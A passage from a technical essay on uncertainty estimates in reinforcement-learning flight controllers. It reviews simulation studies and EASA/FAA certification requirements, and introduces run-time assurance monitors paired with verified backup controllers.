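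SAC came second on mean reward, which is puzzling because it is the method designed to maximise the mean. Bryant and colleagues suspect that SAC had trouble converging, meaning that training had not brought it to the best policy it could learn. Their figures support this. A successful flight earned about 101.3 points and a detected one almost nothing, so the mean reward is very nearly 101.3 times the chance of escaping detection, which gives 76.3 for SAC and 88.1 for the other controller.

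When a flight earns either a fixed reward or nothing, a cautious controller should behave the same way as one that maximises average reward. If R is the reward for success and p is the probability of detection, the mean is (1 − p)R and, as long as p is below α, CVaR is (1 − p/α)R. Both rise only if p falls, so a fully trained SAC controller should have avoided the radar about as well as the risk-aware one. Discounting complicates this a little, because a detour delays the reward. At the discount factor used, 0.995, a detour that cut detection from 24.7% to 13.0% would raise the average discounted reward if it took fewer than about 29 extra steps.

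The experiment is therefore better evidence that the new method trains well than that caution makes flights safer. Good training is useful, but it is hard to tell which part of the method produced it, because Bryant and colleagues added the distributional critics, the bonuses and CVaR together and did not test them separately. They report results for only one trained controller of each kind, though training results can vary a great deal from run to run. Their ensemble had only two critics, the smallest number possible, and they leave open how many would be enough for safety.

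The task is easy to cover in training because the aircraft stays at constant altitude and can only turn. Climbs, speed changes and moving radars would multiply the possible situations, including those that rarely come up in training.

Bryant and colleagues also mapped the two uncertainties for an aircraft heading west. The aleatoric measure was high near the radar, where detection is a matter of chance. The epistemic measure was high far from the radar, where the controller had spent little time once it had found a good route. Both results match the theory. They also show that unfamiliarity is not the same as danger. The open sky far from the radar was the safest place on the map, but an alarm that used only the epistemic measure would have gone off there and not beside the radar.

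The map also shows the two kinds of uncertainty mixing. The aleatoric measure, which is meant to capture chance, stayed high just west of the radar, and Bryant and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration behind the radar. If they are right, the measure was reflecting a lack of knowledge.

### Delft's simulated business jet

Homola and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have tried distributional critics on a harder task. They trained controllers to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation II 100 times a second, so that the jet followed commanded pitch and roll angles. Each training flight lasted 30 seconds, but ended early, with a large penalty, if the jet dropped below 100 metres, pitched beyond 60 degrees or rolled beyond 75 degrees.

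They changed the score that the policy maximises from the average return Q to

$$Q(s,a) + \mu\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted returns. Suppose one movement of the controls has an average return of −300 with a σ of 20, and another has −290 with a σ of 50. With μ = 0 the policy prefers the second. With μ = −1 the scores are −320 and −340, so the policy prefers the first. Homola and colleagues trained a cautious controller that started with μ = −1 and a risk-seeking one that started with μ = +1. They compared these with plain SAC and with a distributional SAC that ignored σ.

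The tracking error, as a percentage of the largest commanded angle, was 23.5% for plain SAC, 5.95% for distributional SAC, 3.95% for the cautious controller and 9.36% for the risk-seeking one. Most of the improvement came from predicting the range of returns, and caution cut the remaining error by another third. Plain SAC's figure includes training runs that failed to converge, which earlier work had left out.

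The cautious controller also trained more safely. It stopped breaking the limits on altitude, pitch and roll after about 25 training flights, compared with about 125 for the risk-seeking controller and 250 for plain SAC. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to continue training in a real aircraft.

Homola and colleagues then tested the controllers in conditions that were not part of training, including a gust, noisy sensors, a near-stall, ice on the wings and a jammed rudder. The cautious controller had the lowest tracking error in all five changed flight conditions and all seven faults, although its lead over distributional SAC was not statistically significant for the jammed rudder. But it oscillated more than the risk-seeking controller, especially after faults in the control surfaces. Homola and colleagues suggest that the cautious controller had overfit to its training conditions.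 Records from one training run support this explanation, because they show that it reached fewer extreme angles of attack than the risk-seeking controller.

A controller that avoids uncertain situations during training learns less about them, so it may be less prepared when one arises. Homola and colleagues propose starting with a large positive μ and lowering it until it is negative, so that the controller explores first and becomes cautious later.

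The near-stall test comes closest to checking whether the critics' uncertainty estimates are meaningful. Pitch commands never exceeded 20 degrees in training, but the test used a command of 40. At that command, the predicted returns fell and their variance rose, as supporters of self-measured uncertainty would hope. The comparison between controllers is less encouraging. The risk-seeking controller had the lowest predicted return and the widest spread, yet it handled the steep command better than distributional SAC did, so choosing between the two by the confidence of their predictions would have selected the worse one.

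None of these controllers used its uncertainty in flight. Homola and colleagues reduced μ steadily to zero over the first 125 training flights, so the cautious controller was cautious only during training. Their results support using uncertainty in training but do not show whether a controller can use it to call for help.

*Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a Delft thesis (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026), extended the method by freezing a trained network and adding a small layer that keeps learning during flight. The frozen network came from the risk-seeking version of the method, with a positive μ. The thesis compared it with networks from plain and distributional SAC, each with and without the adapting layer, in a simulation of the same jet. The table gives the total tracking error in percent, averaged over eight repetitions.

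| Condition | Plain SAC, fixed | Risk-seeking, fixed | Plain SAC, adapting | Distributional SAC, adapting | Risk-seeking, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6.30 | 8.30 | 2.18 | 4.04 | 2.64 |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | 8.56 | 9.73 | 6.81 | 7.25 | 5.99 |
| Rudder stuck at −15° | 71.84 | 67.07 | 35.74 | 24.68 | 28.68 |
| Horizontal tail reduced by 30% | 8.68 | 11.96 | 3.42 | 5.68 | 4.13 |
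| Icing | 6.83 | 8.92 | 2.45 | 4.36 | 2.94 |

Adapting in flight reduced the error far more than uncertainty-aware training did. Plain SAC with the adapting layer was the most accurate controller in three of the five conditions. In icing, the risk-seeking version was the best only for pitch, although the thesis names it as the best in that condition. However, the risk-seeking version moved the control surfaces more smoothly and coped best when the elevator lost 90% of its effect, a fault that made the distributional version lose control.

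These results fit poorly with the earlier ones. Homola and colleagues found that plain SAC was the worst method by far, with an error of 23.5%. In the thesis, a fixed plain SAC controller had an error of 6.3% without faults and outperformed the fixed risk-seeking controller. Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025), in *Safe & Intelligent Control*, reported that an adapting controller built on distributional SAC was more robust than one built on plain SAC, but the thesis found the reverse in four out of five conditions. The results seem to depend heavily on how well each team trained its plain SAC controller. The same may be true of the radar experiment.

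All the work by Homola and colleagues, by General Atomics and in the thesis was done in simulation. Homola and colleagues recommend flight tests that start with scaled-down models.

### Exploring where the critics disagree

Krupani and colleagues revisited the radar task in 2025, again with an aircraft that could only turn, but the critics represented returns with bell curves instead of quantiles.

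The first experiment rewarded the controller for exploring. An ordinary reward encourages progress towards the goal but little exploration elsewhere, so the critics learn little about places where a real aircraft might end up. Krupani and colleagues added λu_e to the reward, where λ sets the strength of the incentive to explore. They trained four controllers with starting λ values of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and lowered λ towards zero during training because an aircraft should not explore during a mission.

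The incentive sped up learning. Between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, measured epistemic uncertainty fell to about 19% of its earlier value for the controller whose incentive started at 0.001, and to about 37% for the one without an incentive. The controller with the incentive made its largest gains in an area that offered little ordinary reward. After 300,000 to 400,000 steps, however, all four controllers had similar epistemic uncertainty, and at the end of training they behaved alike.

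Training often failed altogether when λ started at 1. The incentive rewards the controller for finding disagreement among the critics, which normally shrinks once they have data from the new states. When λ was too large, the controller increased the disagreement faster than the critics could reduce it, and it did not recover within a million steps. The right size of λ also depends on the size of the task's rewards, so developers have to choose it for each task, which requires some of the expert tuning that the method was meant to avoid.

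### Alarms and giving up control

A controller that can measure its uncertainty still needs a rule for when that uncertainty is too high. Bryant and colleagues gave the example of letting the aircraft act only while the epistemic measure was below 0.0007. That threshold applies only to their experiment, because it depends on the reward scale and the particular critics. They admit that experts would have to tune it.

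Krupani and colleagues offer a more general scale. Reinforcement learning of this type stores its experiences during training. When training ends, they calculate the mean m and the standard deviation s of each uncertainty measure over the stored data. In flight, the software converts a new value u to

$$\frac{u-m}{s}$$

and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen limit, such as 1. The aircraft then notifies an operator or starts a contingency behaviour, and the controller gets control back when the value drops. Operators could set the limit before the flight or change it on the way.

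This scale measures how unusual a value is compared with training, not how dangerous it is. If the values follow a bell curve, about 16% lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a limit of 1 would set off the alarm in roughly one in six of the stored situations. Krupani and colleagues note that uncertainty is never negative and that a lopsided curve may fit it better, in which case the share would be different. Whatever the curve, the method doesn't determine which limit corresponds to an acceptable chance of failure, so someone still has to decide that.

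In their demonstration, they used a different scale, with uncertainty values normalised over the whole map, and set the limit at 0.6. Above that limit, a hand-written rule took over and steered the aircraft to a region of lower uncertainty, where the learned policy resumed. They plotted one flight, in which control passed from the policy to the rule and back. They did not report how often flights with the rule failed, or whether the radar detected fewer of them.

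The demonstration used aleatoric uncertainty, which is an odd choice for a handover. High aleatoric uncertainty means that the place is risky, and the learned policy may already be handling that risk as well as anything could. Krupani and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that engineers cannot yet fully explain what a learned policy will do, so limited trust is reason enough to restrict it in risky places. They add that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not be separate, so it can be sensible to set a limit on both.

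An alarm is useful if it picks out the flights that would end in detection better than chance would. The radar would detect the risk-aware controller from the first experiment in about 130 of 1,000 flights. If an alarm sounded early on 200 of those 1,000 flights at random, about 26 of the 200 would be flights that end in detection, and the alarm would be useless. If 100 of the 200 were, the alarm would have found most of the bad flights, and a good backup could prevent many of the detections. Neither General Atomics paper makes this comparison or checks the calibration of its estimates, so we don't know which case their alarm is closer to.

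The hand-written rule also depends on the learned critics, because it steers by their uncertainty estimates. If the critics have wrongly learned that a dangerous area is calm, the alarm will not sound when the aircraft enters that area, and the rule may steer the aircraft there after an alarm elsewhere. A backup that used separate sensors or a fixed map of known radars would not share this fault.

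## The certification view: evidence before flight

A civil aviation authority would want evidence for such an alarm from outside the critics that produce it. Certifiers approve an aircraft function when the developer has written down its requirements, traced each one to part of the design, and shown that the finished design meets it. A confidence score is also an output of the design, so it needs evidence just as a turn command does. If a monitor gives the westbound aircraft's left turn a 90% probability of being safe, certifiers will ask how the developer counted safe turns and what the aircraft does when the probability falls to 60%.

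### Severity classes and failure targets

Certifiers demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The guidance that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) apply to large passenger aircraft sorts failures into five classes. Each class has its own development assurance level, which determines how thoroughly the developer must specify, review and test any software involved.

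| Severity | Typical effect | Target rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Below 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
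| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The target of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and it comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways for a system fault to destroy it:

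$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Most unmanned aircraft carry nobody, so their safety targets are based on the risk to people on the ground. Many authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which sorts drone operations into six levels of risk. At level IV, the operator should lose control of the operation no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours, and at level VI no more than about once in a million. The aim is to keep deaths on the ground to roughly one per million flight hours. If one loss of control in 100 kills somebody, losing control once in 10,000 hours meets that target. Unmanned aircraft that carry passengers face much stricter targets, and armed forces set their own.

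Such rates suit hardware because parts such as pumps wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Conventional software does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input, so authorities assign it an assurance level rather than a probability of failure. A trained network is harder to classify because it can make errors at a measurable rate even when it runs exactly as its developers built it.

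SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation in America and Europe, are working on a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance thresholds and accepted errors. These positions are consistent if the developer writes the accepted error rate into the requirements. If the requirements allow a detector to miss one aircraft in 100, the detector is still correct when it misses one, and the rest of the system has to handle the miss.

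A controller's error rate per command is difficult to convert into a failure rate per hour. The drone interceptor described earlier sends 50 commands a second, or 180,000 an hour. If one command in a million were wrong and every wrong command destroyed the aircraft, it would crash about once every five and a half hours. In practice an aircraft usually survives a single bad command that lasts 20 milliseconds, and the danger comes from many in a row. A developer therefore has to measure failures over whole flights as well as errors in single commands.

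### Why conventional software assurance fits trained networks badly

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), assumes that people specified the software's behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain where that assumption does not hold. All three work for aerospace manufacturers, which want approval for machine learning systems.

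Suppose a requirement forbids the aircraft to turn towards a known radar that is less than six miles away. An engineer can point to the lines that implement this rule in hand-written software, but a trained network's behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to the rule by itself. In reinforcement learning, the closest thing to a written requirement during training is the reward. Bryant and colleagues' reward had no explicit penalty for detection, so even a perfect trace from behaviour to reward would not lead to a rule about radars.

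Testers of conventional software also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the program that their tests have exercised. A program with separate branches for "radar ahead" and "no radar ahead" needs at least one test of each, and an untested branch shows that the tests are incomplete. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, so the measure doesn't show what the testers left out.

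Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's limited processor, and the conversion can change its behaviour slightly. Lockheed Martin's team found in the AlphaDogfight Trials that even slight changes can matter.

DO-178C does not prove that a conventional program is free of mistakes, but it gives reviewers several chances to find them, by reading the requirements, reading the code and running the tests. Reviewers can learn little from reading a trained network's weights, so much more depends on testing and on the quality of the training data. Two industry reports, published in 2020 and 2021, concluded that the traditional methods could not by themselves give enough confidence in machine learning.

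### EASA's levels of autonomy

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, gives objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can apply it to a particular project. In November 2025 the agency published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, as the first step towards binding rules. In June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the objectives to systems that act with little or no human involvement.

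A system's level depends on how much human involvement remains. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels. At level 0, software gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user. At level 1 it helps a person perceive or decide, and at level 2 it takes actions under human oversight. At level 3 it may operate with limited human intervention or none. A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03 and explains how level 3 divides. At level 3A, a person at a distance steps in when the system raises an alert, and at level 3B no person takes part.

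A learned controller's level therefore depends on the remote pilot's role. The controller is a level 2 system if the pilot watches the whole flight and can override it at any time, even though no pilot can check each of 50 commands a second. Krupani and colleagues propose that the aircraft notify an operator when its uncertainty is high, which is closer to level 3A. The safety of such an aircraft depends heavily on these notifications, because an operator who receives none has no reason to intervene.

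These levels measure a system's authority, which is separate from the severity of a failure. A level 3 drone that inspects crops over an empty field might do little harm if it failed, while a level 1 assistant that gives an airline pilot wrong information on approach could contribute to many deaths. EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence to require.

### Operating conditions, data and generalisation

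EASA's main addition to conventional practice is *learning assurance*, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process until there is adequate confidence that the model meets its requirements. The model must also generalise, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data, and be robust to small disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how learning assurance extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which requirements run down one side and tests up the other. A second V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, making the whole process W-shaped.

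The process starts from the operational design domain. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 uses this domain in place of the missing trace from requirement to code. The developer cannot explain which rule produced a turn, but can show that it happened in conditions for which they had tested the network. This makes a precise description of the domain very important. It should give the wind speed, the gusts, the aircraft's weight, the sensor faults and the combinations of these that the controller must handle, rather than a vague term such as "moderate wind".

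*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA's guidance gives developers little help in translating assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the learned part, and then into a network.

EASA's data objectives require the developer to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and to verify the data against that definition. The developer must also keep records linking each model version to its data and training run. These objectives fit a network that learns to recognise runways from labelled photographs. A controller trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting in a simulator, so changing the policy also changes the data. To judge whether such data represent real flight, an assessor would have to examine the simulator, the starting conditions and the amount of exploration.

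Issue 02 also asks for performance tests on independent data and for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. A textbook bound shows what such a guarantee looks like. If a model makes errors in a fraction ê of n independent test cases, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate e satisfies

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that erred in 1% of the tests would have a true error rate of at most about 2.2%. This bound holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the real operation. Ten thousand successive moments from one flight are far from independent. An unexpected crosswind changes the mix of conditions, and the bound then no longer holds.

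Testing every combination of conditions is impossible, even in simulation. If a developer describes the domain with 15 quantities and divides each into ten ranges, there are 10^15 combinations. Simulating one flight for each would take more than 30,000 years at 1,000 flights a second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA wants evidence of stable behaviour across the whole domain, including rare combinations of conditions, and that no finite set of tests can provide this for a large input space.

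Mathematical proof can cover some of what tests miss. Reluplex was the first solver of its type made for deep neural networks. To prove that a network never produces a forbidden output for a given range of inputs, such a solver searches for an input in that range that does produce it. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole range. Researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. But these proofs concern the network's outputs and don't show that the sensors supplied the right inputs or that the aircraft responded as expected.

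EASA expects the developer to document each conversion of the trained model for use on the aircraft and to show that the conversion has not degraded the model. If the onboard processor changes later, the developer must work out which parts of the evidence need repeating.

### EASA on monitoring and uncertainty

EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect falling performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. Its guidance also calls for data to be recorded for continuing safety assessment and accident investigation. An operator could use these records to check a monitor's calibration if they include what happened after each prediction.

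Issue 02 of EASA's guidance lists the uncertainties that machine learning brings among the main challenges it addresses. According to mefby's summary, the proposed Issue 03 accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and it aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead of perfect proof. The developer defines the conditions in which the system may operate and adds safeguards for the rest.

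According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind ED-324 noted that existing standards do not address the uncertainties that data-driven design introduces. It also warned that developers must account for these uncertainties wherever a learned system connects to a conventional one. An ordinary autopilot, for example, accepts a heading of 270 degrees but cannot use an attached confidence of 0.8. Developers have to write a rule for handling that confidence value and test it like any other rule.

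All these passages require the developer to limit and account for uncertainty, but they don't specify how accurate an aircraft's own estimate of its uncertainty should be.

For explainability, EASA wants users to receive understandable and reliable information about how a system reached its result, at a suitable time and in suitable detail. Engineers and investigators need a more technical account. When nobody can fully understand a model, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. An uncertainty display could help a remote pilot, but a pilot with three seconds to decide would learn very little from a reading such as "epistemic variance 0.0009".

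### Whether the rules cover reinforcement learning

EASA defines machine learning to include reinforcement learning, according to a slide by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, but developers do not yet have a settled route to approval for it. Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and requires training to finish before the system enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose learned parts are below assurance levels A and B. That first group excludes both reinforcement learning and the most critical functions.

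Proposed Issue 03 widens the scope to include reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, and EASA invited comments on it until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). Developers can now see what the agency may expect of a learned controller, but the document is still a consultation draft of non-binding guidance, so meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval.

The binding rules are further behind. NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes this as the first of two proposals, with the second planned for 2026. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* includes the regulations on unmanned aircraft and their operation among those EASA intends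 to amend. The same document bases the work on Issue 02, so rulemaking that will apply to drones that fly by reinforcement learning started from guidance written mainly for another kind of learning.

The joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has a similar gap. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the first issue in June 2026, and the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

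The first issue of the standard will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to assurance level C. Under the failure classes for large aircraft, level C corresponds to major failures. A network that stabilises a passenger jet would need level A, because its failure could destroy the aircraft, so the standard would not cover it even if it were a supervised model.

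The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of ED-324. Before that, EUROCAE plans a separate report comparing the needs of reinforcement learning with what ED-324 covers, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The report will identify gaps in the standard, but developers will not have a method to follow until the second issue is published or an authority agrees to one for a particular project.

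### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, and that systems whose performance comes from learning pose a new challenge. It does not set detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast the FAA's approach with that of EASA in Europe, which writes general guidance before approving applications. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and agrees on the evidence for each in a document called an issue paper.

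Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, has taken a small neural network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose a low-criticality task (level D) so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that explains how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The network received no relief from the requirements for being one small part of a larger system.

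The case shows that a route to certification exists for some neural networks. But this network differs greatly from a learned controller, because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation and a conventional algorithm supplies known answers to compare it with. Nobody has such answers for a controller that must turn to avoid a radar.

The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which developers should write requirements and provide evidence:

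- *Precision* is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data.
- *Behaviour* includes what the model does outside its operational design domain as well as inside it.
- *Expected error* is a statistical measure of its error in use.
- *Level of confidence* is a quantitative assessment of how good the output is.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
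- *Data completeness* means that the data cover all the valid inputs.

Of the six properties on the FAA's list, level of confidence is the closest to the uncertainty estimates in the previous section. The developer must support all six with evidence, so a model with high confidence and a large expected error would fail the assessment. The list also requires the developer to describe what happens outside the design domain, where the critics may agree on a wrong answer. The radar experiments left that case open.

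Both agencies look for evidence that an assessor can examine independently of the model's own confidence estimates, but they differ on how much of it should come from the developer's process. Training records can reveal gaps in the data that a final test would miss, but errors can remain even after careful work, and testing the finished model can reveal them. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the FAA's emphasis on the finished model seems more useful for now, because no settled standard defines careful training.

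### What a certifiable uncertainty output would specify

To get certification credit for an uncertainty estimate, a developer would have to turn it into a function with requirements. The list below combines the demands described above, but no regulator issued it in this form. The example is an alarm for an unmanned aircraft with a learned controller and a backup, and its figures are illustrative.

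| Item | Example requirement | Nearest source clause |
|---|---|---|
| Event predicted | The aircraft will pass within 150 metres of terrain or another aircraft in the next 10 seconds | EASA: a defined intended function |
| Permitted misses and false alarms | At most 1 event in 200 missed, and at most 1 false alarm in 100 flight hours | FAA characteristics in Bezzecchi and colleagues: expected error and level of confidence, with no set figures |
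| Valid conditions | Wind below 12 metres per second, no icing, satellite positioning available | EASA: the boundaries of the operational domain. FAA: data completeness |
| Response time | The alarm sounds at least 3 seconds before the event | EASA's definition of explainability in Bezzecchi and colleagues: appropriate timing, for information given to people |
| Independence from the controller | The monitor has its own position sensor and does not use the controller's critics | Proposed Issue 03 in mefby's summary: an independent oversight system for some level 3 operations |
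| Action triggered | The backup takes control, climbs and holds its position | EASA: alerting, override and recovery |
| Checks in service | The operator records every alarm and every event without one, and compares both rates with the limits | EASA: monitoring of performance and data after deployment |

The match is weakest for response time and independence. EASA's wording on timing concerns explanations for people, but a machine that reacts in 20 milliseconds needs a different requirement. The independence clause is in a consultation draft and applies to oversight of the whole operation.

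The event must come first, because the other items have no meaning without it. It must be something an assessor can count after a flight, which rules out "high uncertainty". For example, an assessor can count passes within 150 metres of terrain and work out how often the alarm missed one.

The failure target then sets the permitted miss rate. Suppose the learned controller alone would lose the aircraft once in 100 flight hours, and the target is once in 10,000. The monitor and backup together must prevent 99 losses in every 100. If the monitor misses a fraction m of the dangerous events, and the backup fails in a fraction b of the rest, they need

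$$1-(1-m)(1-b) \le 0.01$$

With a backup that fails once in 200 takeovers, m can be at most about 0.005, or one missed event in 200. A better backup would allow the monitor to miss slightly more events. If the backup failed more than once in 100 takeovers, even a perfect monitor could not meet the target.

False alarms need their own limit, because a monitor that sounded constantly would never miss anything. A monitor that checks the aircraft 50 times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would produce 1.8 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one in 100 flight hours, it could raise no more than one in 18 million checks. These figures count each false alarm separately, whereas real ones tend to come in clusters. False alarms can also be dangerous. If one unnecessary takeover in 10,000 destroyed the aircraft, 1.8 such takeovers an hour would exceed the target for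 losses even if the learned controller had no faults.

Krupani and colleagues' alarm meets few of these requirements. It triggers an action, but it responds to an unusual value rather than a defined event, its miss rate is unknown, and it depends on the controller's own critics. The uncertainty estimate still has value as an input to a monitor, but somebody has to design that monitor.

Developers could use critics' disagreement sooner in a less demanding role, to pick out states where the controller needs more tests. Engineers could then run those tests and judge the results themselves. EASA suggests that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool if they fully and independently verify its output. A tool used to propose extra tests might meet that condition, but one used to leave tests out would not, because nobody would check the omitted cases.

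### The objection from adaptive systems

Opponents can argue that this approach excludes controllers that would make flying safer, leaving a damaged aircraft with a less capable controller when adaptation would help most. In the Delft thesis, for example, the adapting layer halved plain SAC's tracking error after the rudder jammed. The first issue of ED-324 excludes adaptive models. The FAA also distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed, from learning systems, which continue to change, and its first approvals will concentrate on fixed ones.

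Certifiers reply that evidence about a network does not automatically apply once the network has changed its weights. If testers examine a controller on Monday and it adjusts its weights during Tuesday's flight, the version in the aircraft on Wednesday is untested. The roll oscillations on NASA's adaptive F-15B show that the concern is practical, and the Delft simulations cannot show how often adaptation would do harm in a real aircraft.

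A developer could limit how far and how fast the weights may change, then prove that every permitted version is safe. That would give certifiers a fixed set of networks to assess. But the limits might remove much of the benefit, since an event such as a jammed rudder calls for a large change.

Regulators are also leaving room for evidence to accumulate. The FAA's roadmap favours starting with functions of low criticality and treats unmanned and experimental aircraft as good places to gain experience. EASA can set special conditions for individual projects before general rules exist. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the agency may first approve systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect traffic. Both are very different from a controller that adapts to damage, and a critic could fairly object that a cautious start does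 not help an aircraft that needs such a controller now.

Proposed Issue 03 partly answers the objection. Safety assessments have traditionally covered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. According to mefby, EASA now proposes a *net safety benefit*, under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would be of little help to an adaptive controller on a passenger jet. It could matter more on a small unmanned aircraft, where a failure usually does less harm.

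EASA also proposes *shadow operations*, in which a new system runs during real flights to gather data. This works well for a detector, because engineers can compare its output with what was there. It gives weaker evidence for a controller. If the shadow controller proposes a left turn and the aircraft goes right, the flight data don't include the result of the left turn, so engineers have to estimate it in simulation.

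The objection is strongest against the ban on learning in flight. It is weaker as a complaint about reinforcement learning in general, because a controller trained this way can fly with fixed weights, as the drone interceptor does. The certifiers' argument about untested versions does not apply to such a controller. It is still excluded because there is no agreed method for assessing its simulator, its reward and the data it generated. EUROCAE's report on that subject is not due until mid-2027.

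## The case for a verified monitor and backup controller

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft fly under a learned controller before anyone has agreed how to assess the simulator, reward and data used to train it. Engineers prove that a small monitor and a simple backup controller will keep the aircraft within stated limits whatever the learned controller commands, so they do not have to prove the learned controller itself.

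Fighter jets already carry a system of this kind to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS contains no model of the pilot, so it would have made the same recovery if the student had been awake and disoriented, or if a neural network had been flying.

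This approach suits learned controllers mainly because the proof covers only the monitor, the backup controller and the aircraft. A network with ten times as many weights is no harder to guard, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. The proof would also still hold if the weights changed during flight. This answers the objection about adaptive controllers only in part, because a jammed rudder also changes what the backup controller can do.

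### How the monitor checks a command

The monitor sits between the learned controller and the aircraft, and repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a left turn.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, using the aircraft's estimated state and a model of its motion.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still recover the aircraft from the predicted state.
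4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If it could not, the software corrects the command or hands control to the backup.

The simplest version only accepts a command or switches to the backup. Engineers call it a Simplex filter, and *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule in a form equivalent to

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

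where u_des is the learned controller's command, u_b is the backup's, u_act is the one that the aircraft carries out, and C_S is the set of recoverable states.

Suppose the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe. Any command the monitor accepts leaves the aircraft in another recoverable state. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup flies and keeps the aircraft safe. The aircraft therefore never leaves the recoverable states, even if the learned controller outputs random numbers.

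Krupani and colleagues' alarm, by contrast, responds to the critics' own uncertainty, so it can fail along with the critics.

A monitor does not make a bad controller useful. A learned controller that kept diving at the ground would keep triggering the backup, and the aircraft would survive without completing its mission. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

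### States from which the backup can recover

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that obey the safety limits from states that are actually safe. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour still obeys the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could stop it in time.

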